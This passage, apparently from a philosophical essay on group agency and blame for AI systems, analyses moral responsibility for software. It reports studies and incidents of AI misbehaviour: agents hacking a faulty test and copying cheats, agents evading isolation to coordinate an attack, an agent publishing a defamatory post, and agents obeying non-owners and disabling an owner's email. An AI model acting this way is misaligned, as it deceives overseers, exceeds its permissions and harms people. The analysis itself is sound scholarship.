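List and Pettit's argument supports attributing the view that the system acts on to the system itself. In the version with three requirements, no program holds that view, so it cannot be attributed to any of them. The system's findings are also consistent with each other. To overturn the verdict, the family's lawyer has to attack one of the findings behind it, as with a verdict reached by a person. And if a group acts on a view that none of its members holds, it may be unfair to hold the members responsible for what the group does.

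The argument that the system is "only a voting rule" starts from the fact that its verdict depended on the rule the engineer chose. If the system had voted on the conclusion instead, the same answers would have cleared the family. A clerk could work out either verdict from the table by hand, and nobody would think the table had made a judgment.

Flanagan (2017) rejects List and Pettit's assumption that a group's intention need not follow from its members' attitudes by a rule such as majority voting. The theorems show that a group that must follow such a rule will sometimes be inconsistent, so Flanagan concludes that group agency, unlike individual agency, is not rational. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, object that the theorems' conditions cannot naturally be read as a description of groups. One reason to agree is that people on a committee talk to one another. If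 A, B and C were human, C would mention the earlier form and the other two would probably change their minds. The conditions fit the three programs much better, since each answers once and passes the answer on.

People can also vote tactically. If B were a person who wanted the family cleared, B could pretend to believe that the income was declared. The premise that it was undeclared would then lose by two votes to one, and the group would report no fraud. To explain this verdict, one would have to look at B's motives rather than the group's reasons.

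For these three programs, "only a voting rule" is the better answer because the system does nothing with its judgment except pass it on. It has no goal that a wrong verdict would frustrate. It also cannot reconsider, whereas judges who noticed that their findings contradicted each other could discuss which one to give up. Following a rule would not by itself disqualify the system, since a caseworker's brain may follow rules too.

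### Testing a group for agency

Researchers have begun to test for group agency by experiment. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, count a group as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal predicts what it does. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all, who vote on how much their country will pollute. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution up to a point and lose from the world's total. Each citizen's utility is aq − bq² − dQ², where q is their country's pollution, Q is the world's total, and a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen.

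The researchers then reduced some citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. They tried to predict the new levels by treating each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form, and compared these predictions with a baseline that assumed nothing would change.

| Voting rule | Error when countries are treated as agents | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
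| Citizens pay for the cost their vote imposes on others | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| One citizen, picked at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

So a voting rule can make a group behave like an agent, and some rules do this much better than others. The simulation is deliberately simple, and a country can be predictable in this way without having beliefs or understanding anything.

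On the other hand, Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, parts that never change how they behave in response to changes elsewhere cannot combine into an agent, except in a trivial sense. The three checking programs are parts of this kind, because each applies the same procedure whatever happens to the families. The office is different, since its staff would change their procedures after a court ruling.

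A system can pass this test without including any people. For example, neither the actor program nor the critic program in Kenton and colleagues' design aims at reward by itself. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple version of this design, describing the pair as one agent that aims at reward correctly summarises the detailed description. A software system can therefore have a goal that none of its parts has, at least if a goal is something that guides behaviour.

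### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

List suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence, with social instead of electronic hardware. In his October 2026 interview with Franklin and Rachman, he called groups arguably the first artificial agents and named the Roman Catholic Church as one of the oldest that still exist. Societies have had a long time to decide how to treat such agents, and he thinks their decisions offer at least a template for AI, though not all of them apply.

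A software system most resembles a company when something goes wrong. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the company's safety procedures were terrible, yet the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the deaths. List and Pettit think the company itself should have been held responsible. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), List argues that the responsibility of such a group does not reduce to that of individuals.

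This does not excuse the people involved. List holds that members of a group share responsibility for its acts if they knowingly carried them out, authorised them or designed the organisation that produced them. The manager of the benefits office did at least two of these things.

A group also has to be fit to be held responsible. Besides the usual knowledge and control, it must be able to judge right from wrong and act on that judgment. Many companies have ethics committees and compliance departments for this purpose. List sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not meet the same conditions, but says existing systems may not.

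The comparison fails in at least two ways. People are parts of a firm, and a firm cannot act unless some of them do. An AI system has designers and operators, but it is not made of them, and it may need no one once it is running. The voting theorems concern how a group's views depend on its members' views, so they don't show whether an AI system's conduct reduces to that of its designers. List accepts this but replies that he doesn't need a theorem here, because designers only cause what the system does, and causing something to act is different from being part of it.

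The other failure concerns punishment. A court can strip a corporation of its assets. List asked Franklin and Rachman, "But in the AI case?" The notice-writing agent owns nothing that a court could take. In 2021 List had proposed that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it is fit to be held responsible or if human representatives take over its responsibility in full, backed by assets or insurance. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on his article, replies that the demand for "moral" AI is too onerous and that a transfer of liability can fill a gap only if holding the group responsible already has an independent justification.

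Giving AI systems money of their own may not help much either. Claudio Zucca, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), points out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide a business among many of them. For example, a company with £1 million can pay for £1 million of damage, but if its owner splits it into 1,000 entities with £1,000 each, the one that does the damage can pay only £1,000. Many such entities may also run on the same model, so one defect can cause harm through all of them at once.

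A fine works on a company largely because its owners and managers mind losing money. A fine on an AI entity would also work through whoever owns it. That may be reason enough to impose one, but the owner, not the AI entity, would feel the punishment.

### How cheating spread among 20,000 agents

When Franklin and Rachman asked whether recent AI systems showed early signs of group agency, List brought up a 1990s study of exams by the political scientist Nicholas Miller. Miller imagined a student who gave the most common answer in the class to every multiple-choice question. This student did much better on average than the real ones. A group can produce an impressive result like this without being an agent, since nobody would say that the imaginary student wanted to pass, or sat the exam at all.

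The same possibility has to be considered with groups of AI agents that behave badly. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them built on one OpenAI model, and fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in writing beforehand. Every agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code contained a wrong answer, so correct code would fail. Its instructions were not to get round the tests and to report the problem if it could not finish. An agent cheated if it broke this rule to pass the faulty test, for example with code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer.

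In most of the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Vaid usually planted the first cheat, then changed one thing at a time. These are the main results, which come from several different experiments:

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, before the record had any entries | 33% |
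| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| An accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| A cheat in the record after review by another AI, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |
| A new problem, after an accepted cheat on the previous one | 70% |
| A new problem, after an empty record on the previous one | 32% |

The 33% cheating rate in new teams came from one sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated, although their record was just as empty.

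Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could read the latest code of six neighbours, none of it labelled as accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12%. On another problem, no agent in any network followed the planted cheater.

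The figures can be explained without supposing that the network decided as a group to cheat. Each agent had its own problem to solve and could see a way to pass in a neighbour's code. Vaid's two proposed explanations, that the "accepted" label worked as permission and that the record supplied a method, both describe effects on a single agent. The difference between models also lies in how individual agents behaved. Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which its record contained an accepted cheat.

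A group with a goal would probably try another method when its first one failed, as a firm that loses a supplier looks for another. Nothing in the results suggests that the networks compensated for the warnings in this way. Vaid designed the experiments to measure how cheating spreads, not to detect a group's goal, so they cannot rule out such a goal. But copying between neighbours is enough to explain what happened.

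The small teams with a labelled record come closer to an organisation, because they had a rule for what counted as accepted work. Vaid writes that the automatic check supplied the group's norm. When the experimenter added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. But the experimenter wrote both the rule and the line about the audit, and the teams had no procedure for changing either, whereas French's directors can vote to stop buying factories.

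An experiment with language models also weakens the argument from voting. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes a game in which pairs of language-model agents each pick a word and earn a reward if the words match. Each agent has information only about its own recent rounds and is not told that it belongs to a group. Some populations settled on the word that their members disfavoured when choosing alone. The outcome became more predictable as populations grew, but the size at which one word was certain to win ranged from two agents to around ten thousand.

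As with the three checking programs, the group's result goes against its members' leanings. But the population has no aim of its own, since each agent is only trying to match its partner. A group can therefore settle on something its members don't favour without being an agent.

### The message board

A harder case comes from OpenAI's security tests in 2026. *The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) bases its account on an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They developed markers such as HOLD and VETO, claimed tasks and handed work to coordinators. When a coordinator disappeared, others took over its projects. One agent wrote "We should obey collective"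 in its reasoning, and some risked ending their own runs to get information for the rest.

Grinbaum calls the result "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation". The agents treated the group's conventions as reasons for what they did next, which made the group more than an aggregate, although he warns that an agent's written reasoning may not show what caused its behaviour. The group fell short of corporate agency because its membership kept changing, it had no single procedure for making decisions, and no institution could hold it responsible.

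This seems about right, and the persistence of projects is the strongest evidence for a group agent here. If work continues towards the same end after the agents that began it have gone, it is useful to explain the work by the group's goal, as it is for the benefits office when its staff change. Vaid's networks give no reason to explain them this way. But in this case several coordinators were active at once, and the most prominent did not lead the attack, so some projects may have had a goal even though the group as a whole had none.

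### A system with no people in it

Suppose a later group of software agents had a stable membership and a proper way of making decisions, so that it clearly met List's conditions for agency. Many philosophers would still say that it could not be responsible for anything, because it would have no human members.

H. D. Lewis argued in 1948, during the debate over German collective guilt, that only individuals act and answer for their actions. A weaker view accepts that firms act but holds that they can respond to moral reasons only through their members. If a family complains to a company's ethics committee, for example, the company can recognise that it has treated them badly only because someone on the committee does. On this view, a system made wholly of software would lack this ability because it has no human members.

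A referee put this objection to List, who answered that what matters is whether the organisation as a whole responds when someone challenges it with reasons, wherever that ability comes from. Pettit calls this being "conversable". People are one way of giving an organisation this ability, and there may be others.

The objection needs a further premise, because even if every firm responds to reasons through its members, other things might respond to them in another way. A human being, for example, responds to reasons without containing smaller beings that do. Critics can reply that every familiar case, including the firm, involves a conscious person who understands the reasons, and that defenders of software have not yet produced a case that does not.

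Suppose a company replaces the five people on its ethics committee with language models, one at a time, and the committee's letters stay as thoughtful as before. The critics would say that the company can no longer answer for itself once the last person has left. List would say that it still can, if the committee actually responds to reasons rather than just producing letters that read as if it did. He does not claim that any AI system does this yet.

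The two views agree about the chain of programs that handled the family's complaint with no one watching. The reviewing agent only reran the score, so no argument from the family could have changed the result. Adding a hundred more programs that did the same would not have helped. But the office still had a manager who could have read the complaint and restored the money. On List's view, the family can blame the office for setting things up so that nobody would, and can blame the manager too.

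## Whether a software component can deserve blame

The family may be angry with the programs as well as with the office and its manager. But even if the notice-writing agent really acted when it sent its letter, that isn't enough for it to deserve blame. Toddlers act too, and they are exempt from blame. Philosophers disagree about what else is required.

### What blame requires

In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), the British philosopher P. F. Strawson argued that resentment responds to the attitude behind an injury and includes a demand for some basic goodwill. If someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent only the contempt. We usually drop the demand for goodwill with small children and people who have severe delusions. We take what Strawson called the *objective attitude* towards them, thinking about how to manage,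 treat or train them instead of how to reason with them.

A fair target of resentment must be able to understand a moral demand and act on it. Fischer and Ravizza develop the second requirement in their account of control. The process behind an act must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that makes sense, though it need not react to all of them. A thief who would leave a wallet alone if a police officer were watching responds to a reason, but he might not respond to moral reasons if he could not see that the owner's poverty also counts against taking it. Some philosophers add that blame must be able to affect its target, through guilt or punishment.

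### Designers, users and freedom

Deborah Johnson thinks that no computer system can be a moral agent by itself. In *Computer systems* (2006), she takes five conditions for action from standard philosophy: an agent with mental states, including an "intending to act"; an outward event, such as a movement; a causal link from the mental states to the event; an effect on the world; and someone whom the effect can help or harm. She accepts that computers plausibly meet all but the first. For example, a signal from a computer can turn off a life-support machine.

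Johnson explains what an intending to act is with the example of two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about Mary. Each thinks Mary is about to do something terrible, wants to stop her and sees a gun. John shoots and Jack does not, because only John formed an intending to act, and it came from his freedom. Some computers also behave in ways that their programming does not determine in advance, but Johnson replies that we cannot know whether this resembles human freedom in the way that matters morally.

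That reply supports only doubt, but Johnson concludes that computers "are not and can never be" independent moral agents. If nobody can tell whether a machine has the right kind of freedom, nobody can know that every future machine will lack it. The premise could also undermine human responsibility, since she admits that human freedom is "somewhat mysterious". If freedom had to be undetermined, and human choices turned out to be determined, her argument would excuse everyone. Fischer and Ravizza, among many others, think people can be responsible even if earlier events fully determine what they do.

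Johnson has another argument that does not depend on freedom. A soldier buries a landmine, and years later a child steps on it and dies. The mine went off without anyone's help, but it differed from a falling rock because a designer had made it to explode under pressure and a soldier had put it there. Johnson applies the same reasoning to a program that looks for vulnerable computers, infects them and learns to do it more efficiently. Its designer and user may no longer know exactly how it works, but she argues that this only means they took a risk. She concludes that computers are "moral entities", which are far from neutral but act only together with the people who make and use them.

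Johnson's argument explains well why designers and users cannot disown what their programs do, but it does not show that a program could never share the blame. If an army trains a soldier and posts him to a checkpoint for its own purposes, and he robs travellers there, he is still to blame. An army also places a landmine for its own purposes, but the soldier can understand what he is doing and refuse to do it. Johnson's argument covers all software, since people will always have made it, directly or indirectly. To show that software can never be blamed, however, the argument needs a further premise about what software lacks.

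### Punishing a machine

One candidate is the ability to suffer punishment. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow argues that we could not sensibly try the aircraft:

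1. Someone is morally responsible for a wrong only if we can make sense of punishing them for it.
2. Punishment requires that its target suffer, in a way that other people could find morally compelling.
3. No machine in existence or on the drawing board can suffer like that.
4. Therefore no such machine is morally responsible for a wrong.

Sparrow considers whether a court could punish a clever enough machine by docking its wages, locking it up, giving it electric shocks or destroying it. None of this would be punishment unless we could feel sympathy for the machine, or remorse on learning that another aircraft had dropped the bomb we punished it for. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever meet this standard, but he leaves the possibility open. Such a machine would be a soldier whose death we ought to mourn, so using it would defeat the purpose of keeping soldiers out of danger.

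Sparrow's argument excuses some human beings, as he intends. Child soldiers can plan and kill, but they cannot fully understand what they have done or why anyone would punish them for it. He places them, along with the machines he expects, in a middle region between things whose actions are other people's responsibility and agents who are responsible for themselves. If such a region exists, there might be no one to blame for some harms.

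The first premise is weaker than it looks, because most blame never leads to punishment. I can blame a colleague for taking credit for my work without wanting her punished. Sparrow needs only the claim that punishment is possible in principle, which is easier to accept.

Sparrow's second premise, that punishment requires suffering, is more doubtful, and he says he is assuming it. Courts fine companies, but companies do not suffer. If the premise is right, List and Pettit were wrong to think that the company behind the *Herald of Free Enterprise* should have been held responsible. On an older view, we punish people to improve their future behaviour, not because they deserve to suffer. Suffering is then only a means, so a machine that could learn without it would not need to suffer.

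A woman who lost all capacity for distress after a brain injury might still understand promises, money and lies. If she then cheated a neighbour out of his savings, I would blame her, even though prison could not make her unhappy. It is less clear whether she could still understand what was wrong with cheating him.

### Moral zombies

Several philosophers think moral understanding requires feeling. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, counts dogs and people as agents but only people as rational agents, because only people can deliberate on reasons. A moral agent must also choose freely and know right from wrong. Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, reports that Himma thinks both abilities require consciousness.

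Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that something that feels nothing can have values only as items on a list. Because it cannot care about anything, she argues, it cannot act for moral reasons or be responsible for failing to. Her example is a zombie, which in philosophy is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one but experiences nothing. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it has responded to her reason, because it does not know what pain feels like.

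Some of Véliz's supporting claims are now dated. She wrote that we can only program an algorithm, not persuade it by giving it good reasons. But if a caseworker now tells the notice-writing agent that families cannot challenge a decision they do not understand, the next letter may well explain the decision. This may not be persuasion, but nobody has reprogrammed the model. Her case therefore depends on the claim that responding to a reason requires feeling its force.

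Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that a being can be a moral agent without being conscious. Kaitlyn, for example, believes that Switzerland is a country and packs her passport accordingly, without the belief feeling like anything. Thea's desire for a marker to write on a whiteboard need not feel like anything either. People also think about other people's pain without feeling it themselves, and a being that had never felt pain could still know that people try to avoid it and that causing it is usually wrong. If such a being believed that helping a stranger was right, wanted to do what was right and helped for that reason, Semler thinks it would have acted for a moral reason.

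Véliz can reply that "wanted" is the word in dispute. Thea wants the marker so that she can share what she knows, and she would presumably be frustrated if she never could. Semler considers this further desire and says that an abstract goal like sharing knowledge has no particular feeling either. That seems true of Thea's desire at most moments, but it does not show that someone who had never felt anything could have such a desire.

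Both sides use psychopaths as an example. Véliz describes them as intelligent people who feel no remorse or sympathy and so cannot appreciate morality, which suggests that intelligence is not enough for moral agency. But psychopaths feel their own pain and pleasure, so their example cannot show that moral agency requires sentience. Semler suggests that they may be moral agents, but bad ones. If moral understanding did require remorse and sympathy, some of the people who commit the most cruel crimes would be excused, a result that some philosophers accept.

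The consciousness argument would rule out blaming any software that feels nothing, however capable. It leaves open whether software that feels something could deserve blame, although Véliz thinks such a machine would probably need a body like ours. Semler does not claim that existing systems are moral agents, and accepts that some kinds of praise, such as praise meant to make someone happy, would be wasted on an unconscious system. The same must be true of blame meant to make someone feel guilty. Feeling may therefore matter more for receiving blame than for understanding what the blame is for.

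### Optimisation and norms

A more recent argument leaves feelings out. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, discusses language models whose training includes reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rank a model's answers, a second program learns to predict their rankings as a single score, and training pushes the model towards answers that score higher. The argument has four steps:

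1. To be governed by norms, a system must have limits that it will not trade for anything, and an alarm that stops it at those limits without first calculating whether stopping pays.
2. A system built wholly on optimisation puts every value on one scale and always pursues the highest score.
3. On a single scale everything has a price, and a system that always pursues the highest score cannot simply stop.
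4. Therefore such a system cannot be governed by norms, and it can bear no responsibility at all.

For example, if accuracy adds 100 points to an answer's score, the system will give up accuracy whenever doing so earns 101 points of user satisfaction. Sarma compares this with an autopilot that keeps flying through a storm when its instruments contradict one another, whereas a human pilot would refuse to keep relying on them.

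Sarma treats the distinction between agents and instruments as all or nothing, and calls the responsibility gap "a mirage produced by attributing partial agency" to such systems. If Sarma is right, designers, deployers and operators cannot shift even a small share of the blame to a language model. Sarma's view does not affect the working definition of a partial agent, which does not cover responsibility.

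The third step is false as it stands. Suppose satisfaction can range only from 0 to 100 points, and any false statement subtracts 101. A true answer then scores at least 0 and a false one at most −1, so no amount of satisfaction can outweigh a known falsehood. Trade-offs return when the system is unsure. A 1% chance of a false statement subtracts only 1.01 points on average, so two extra points of satisfaction would outweigh it. But people also accept small risks of doing wrong, such as when they drive past a school on the way to work. Sarma could answer that the system still only penalizes lying and doesn't forbid it. That may be true, but it is a different objection from saying that enough satisfaction can outweigh any limit.

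Human beings are a problem for the second step because natural selection optimised them, so Sarma has to explain why they can be governed by norms. Sarma's explanation is that selection shaped human brains without controlling everything they do, and people act from the resulting mechanisms instead of constantly maximising their number of descendants. But much the same is true of a language model in use. The program that scored its answers during training normally plays no part when the model writes a letter, and the model produces each word from probabilities shaped by that training.

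Sarma also cites "jailbreaks", in which users talk a model into breaking its rules, as evidence that its limits were only strong preferences. People break rules under pressure too, but Sarma says they could have stopped and failed to. Yet Sarma accepts that no outside observer can prove that the capacity to stop is there, so it is unclear why the same kind of failure should count against the model and not the person.

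The argument may even excuse the caseworker. Sarma warns that people who check AI output under time pressure turn into optimisers, clearing the queue instead of judging each case, and can lose the capacity to stop at all. Someone who has spent years giving each file two minutes and 24 seconds might have reached that point. Sarma also says such people can recover if their institution changes, which leaves their present responsibility uncertain.

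The argument does not cover all software, because it leaves open whether some other design could respond to norms. Sarma's conditions are also too easy to meet if we read them literally. A lift door that springs back whenever something breaks a beam of light meets them, because it has a limit it never trades away and it stops without calculating anything. Sarma would deny that the door responds to a norm, so the difference must be that a person understands why the limit is there. This brings back the dispute between Véliz and Semler.

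### Moral factors and convincing performances

Some philosophers want a way to say that software matters morally without blaming it. *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (Brey 2014) defines a *moral factor* as anything that helps to determine a moral outcome or someone's moral behaviour. A speed bump is an intentional moral factor because someone put it there to slow traffic, while a pothole that slows traffic is an accidental one. Factors can also be positive, if they help to uphold a moral principle, or negative, if they help to violate it.

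The family's score of 0.86 was a negative factor, and an accidental one, because nobody meant to cut off a family that was entitled to its money. It contributed directly to the outcome by triggering the suspension, and influenced behaviour because it was the first thing the caseworker saw. Brey thinks such an analysis can help assign responsibility, but only to people. People usually respond to a faulty arrangement by redesigning it, whereas with a person they appeal to judgement.

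Language models make this contrast less sharp. If the manager adds "Please tell families which records disagree, because they cannot appeal without knowing" to the agent's instructions, the sentence is worded as an appeal, but it changes the agent's behavior as a redesign would. Brey allowed for something like this when he proposed the term "quasi-moral agent" for an advanced system that can reason about right and wrong, explain its decisions and accept correction, but has no free will and cannot feel blame.

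Coeckelbergh gives appearance a much larger role. He argues that no one can look inside another person's mind, so even courts have to judge people by how they appear. If a machine appeared to be a free and morally aware agent, we would be justified in treating it as *virtually* responsible, whatever was going on inside it. Its blame and punishment would also be virtual. For example, a designer might make a robot that looks unhappy when scolded.

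In 2009 Coeckelbergh thought that no existing machine gave this impression and that people should therefore blame users and designers. An earlier proposal, the Moral Turing Test, also relied on performance. Stahl discussed it in *Information, Ethics, and Computers*. A machine passes, and counts as a moral agent, if questioners cannot tell it from a human in a conversation about morality. Stahl thought the computers of 2004 would have difficulty passing because they did not grasp the meaning of what they processed. Today's language models discuss morality fluently and apologise readily, so tests of this kind are now much easier to pass.

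Appearances deserve distrust because a company can order the ones it wants. An agent that apologises convincingly could draw a family's anger away from the manager who chose the threshold. Coeckelbergh says that some ways of judging appearances are better than others. A careful judge would ask whether the agent's apology reflects anything that affected its earlier conduct, as a court asks whether a defendant's remorse is genuine. But that question is about what lies behind the apology, and his approach was meant to make it unnecessary. He also concedes that staged punishment seems more likely to dehumanise society than to improve it.

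### If all anyone can do is repair it

The office can repair the notice-writing agent, restrict what it does or delete it. Similarly, a hospital may retrain a surgeon who has made a serious mistake, limit the operations she performs or end her employment, and it can do so without blaming her. Blaming her would also involve thinking that she owes the patient an explanation, and perhaps an apology.

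Marking a message as "not junk" does not seem to be a way of blaming an email filter, because the correction makes no demand that the filter could understand or reject. It would count as blame if blame were only a way to improve future behaviour, since a good repair would then do everything that blame could do. In correcting the filter, we take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, without having to suspend any other attitude towards it first.

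Sparrow's point about innocence provides a test. If the office deletes the notice-writing agent because of the missing addresses, and later finds that the office's own instructions were at fault, it has wasted some engineering work. If it had dismissed a clerk for the same reason, it would owe the clerk an apology and probably back pay. People who think the office owes the agent nothing should not call the deletion a punishment, while those who think it owes the agent something already believe that the agent has interests of its own, and so have more reason to take the idea of blaming it seriously.

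The family's anger can still be useful. By calling the letter a disgrace, they tell the office that it has treated them badly, and someone there can change the instructions. But the demand their anger expresses can't be met until it reaches a person.

### The score and the letter

The scoring model clearly cannot deserve blame, because it cannot understand a moral demand. It takes in only the data in the claim, so no reason anyone gives it can change the score of 0.86. The contractor could retrain it on better records, but that would repair the model without giving it reasons. This conclusion does not depend on Johnson's view of freedom, a theory of consciousness or Sarma's claims about optimisation. Even Coeckelbergh's standard gives the same answer, since a number does not look like someone who could have chosen differently. Brey's vocabulary is enough to describe everything that matters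 morally about the model.

The notice-writing agent would have a good excuse for this letter even if it had all the disputed capacities. The office told it only to announce a suspension, and few people would blame a clerk who followed the same instruction on his first day.

The case is harder if the agent finds both addresses in the file, has permission to mention them and leaves them out because shorter letters get better ratings. A clerk who did this would deserve some blame. The agent would probably have written a different letter if someone had told it that the family could not appeal without the addresses, so it shows some of the responsiveness that Fischer and Ravizza look for. However, there is no good evidence that it cares what happens to the family, or that anything the office did to it would count as holding it to account. For now, that makes it a poor target for blame, and an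 apology in its next letter is worth something only if someone at the office means it. Evidence that such systems have feelings could change the verdict on the agent, but not the one on the scoring model.

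## Harm that has no identifiable author

An anonymous threatening letter has an author whom nobody can yet name, but an investigation could identify them. A report by a committee of twelve has twelve part-authors, and perhaps none of them would have written it that way alone, so establishing who wrote it means finding out what each member contributed. A crack in a ceiling that happens to spell a word has no author, though someone may still be responsible for failing to mend the roof.

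Harm done through software can lack an identifiable author for any of these reasons, which are easy to confuse. A company that could look up who changed a setting may prefer to say that the system is too complicated for anyone to be responsible.

### An agent with no known owner

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free library for drawing graphs, with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026 an AI agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to the project. Matplotlib accepts new code only if a human who understands it is involved, so Shambaugh closed the request. The agent then looked up his past work and personal details online and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of being prejudiced, insecure and protective of his "little fiefdom". Shambaugh described the attack in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first in a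 series of four posts on his blog, The Shamblog, and complained that the agent's post presented invented details as fact.

Nobody knew who owned the agent Rathbun. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to the tools of an ordinary computer and lets the model work unattended. Hundreds of thousands of people had copies, and no company could look up the owner or switch the agent off.

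Shambaugh put together a record of the agent's activity. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in. The Shamblog treats this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The schedule is good evidence that a program was doing the work, but a person can send a program one short instruction at any hour, and Shambaugh accepted that someone might have ordered the attack.

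About six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. In a statement quoted on The Shamblog, the operator called the project "a social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that there was no agent and a person wrote the whole thing. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, lists the deployer as unknown.

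Which of these stories is true matters a good deal for blame. An operator who ordered the attack acted from malice, while one who told an agent to publish whatever it liked and never looked was careless. Shambaugh thinks it matters little which is true, because harassment has become easy and hard to trace in any case. But every version includes a person who could be asked for reasons if their name were known.

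Within days, the technology site Ars Technica covered the story and attributed to Shambaugh several quotations that an AI program had made up. The reporter apologised and took responsibility, and the site withdrew the article. More than 1,300 people commented on the site's statement, and they knew whom to blame. Software had produced falsehoods about Shambaugh in both cases, but only in the second could the person responsible be identified.

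The operator confessed anonymously, so nobody can press them to explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack, which the confession did not do. Shambaugh argues that hiring, journalism and law all assume that people can trace an action to an individual. If the individual exists but cannot be traced, the obvious response is to keep better records, for example by tying each agent to a registered owner.

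### Whom the agents obeyed

An agent's registered owner may not be the person behind a particular act. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six OpenClaw agents, each with its own virtual computer and designated owner, and gave them email and chat access. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave.

The agents tended to satisfy whoever was speaking to them most urgently, recently or forcefully, even when that person was not their owner. Some carried out commands on their owner's files for people with no connection to the owner, as long as the request did not look obviously harmful. An agent's instructions named its owner, but the agent could not reliably check who was giving it an order. Shapira and colleagues say the agents lacked a *stakeholder model*, a representation of whom an agent serves, whom else it deals with, whom its actions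 may affect, and what it owes to each of them.

In one case, an agent disabled its owner's email system at the request of someone who was not the owner. It was trying to protect that person's secret and had no tool for deleting a single message. The secret was still recoverable. Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lay with the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who had set no access controls, the developers who allowed the agent to run any command, or the company whose training produced a model that behaves like this.

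The researchers knew one another, so they could at least establish who had asked for what. On the open internet, the person making the request may be as hard to find as Rathbun's operator. Finding the owner would then identify someone who might be to blame for leaving the system open to the request, but not the person who made it.

The study also bears on how Rathbun's operator behaved. In the laboratory, most of the agents' actions began with a human instruction, and even an agent told to work independently usually asked its owner for detailed directions. Technical faults may explain part of this, and Rathbun ran on different models at different times. Still, if agents of this kind tend to ask, the operator's instruction "you respond, dont ask me" looks less like inattention. The operator had also told Rathbun to set up its own reminders and to blog often.

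### Many hands

In the email case, even if we found everyone involved, we would still have five candidates for responsibility, each of whom contributed something. The political scientist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the *problem of many hands*. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for it.

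Governments customarily hold either the person at the top or everyone collectively responsible for such harm. Thompson thought that both approaches distort the idea of responsibility. They can lead governments to condemn a minister who never heard of the decision or a clerk who argued against it.

Thompson preferred to examine each official separately, asking whether that person helped to cause the outcome and whether they did so willingly. In the benefits office, the contractor might deny causing the outcome, on the grounds that a score stops no payments until someone else sets a threshold. This is a bad excuse, since the office bought the score in order to act on it. The caseworker has a much better excuse, about knowledge and choice, and might say that two minutes was too short a time to notice the addresses. Thompson's method takes longer than blaming the minister, but it allows different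 verdicts on different people.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing. She listed it as one of four barriers to accountability, along with treating software errors as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software while disclaiming liability for it. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its software contained errors, but the manufacturer had also left out mechanical safety locks that an earlier model had, and hospital staff, who had little say in how the machine worked, saw error messages with almost no explanation.

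Everyone in that story can be identified, and their conduct isn't especially hard to explain. An inquiry has to examine the machine's history and ask what each person could reasonably have done differently. It may find that many people are each a little to blame, which is unsatisfying for an injured patient but is still a finding about responsibility. The same is true of the British tax authority's travel-data scheme, which went wrong because of decisions made by several officials.

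### Two silent reviewers

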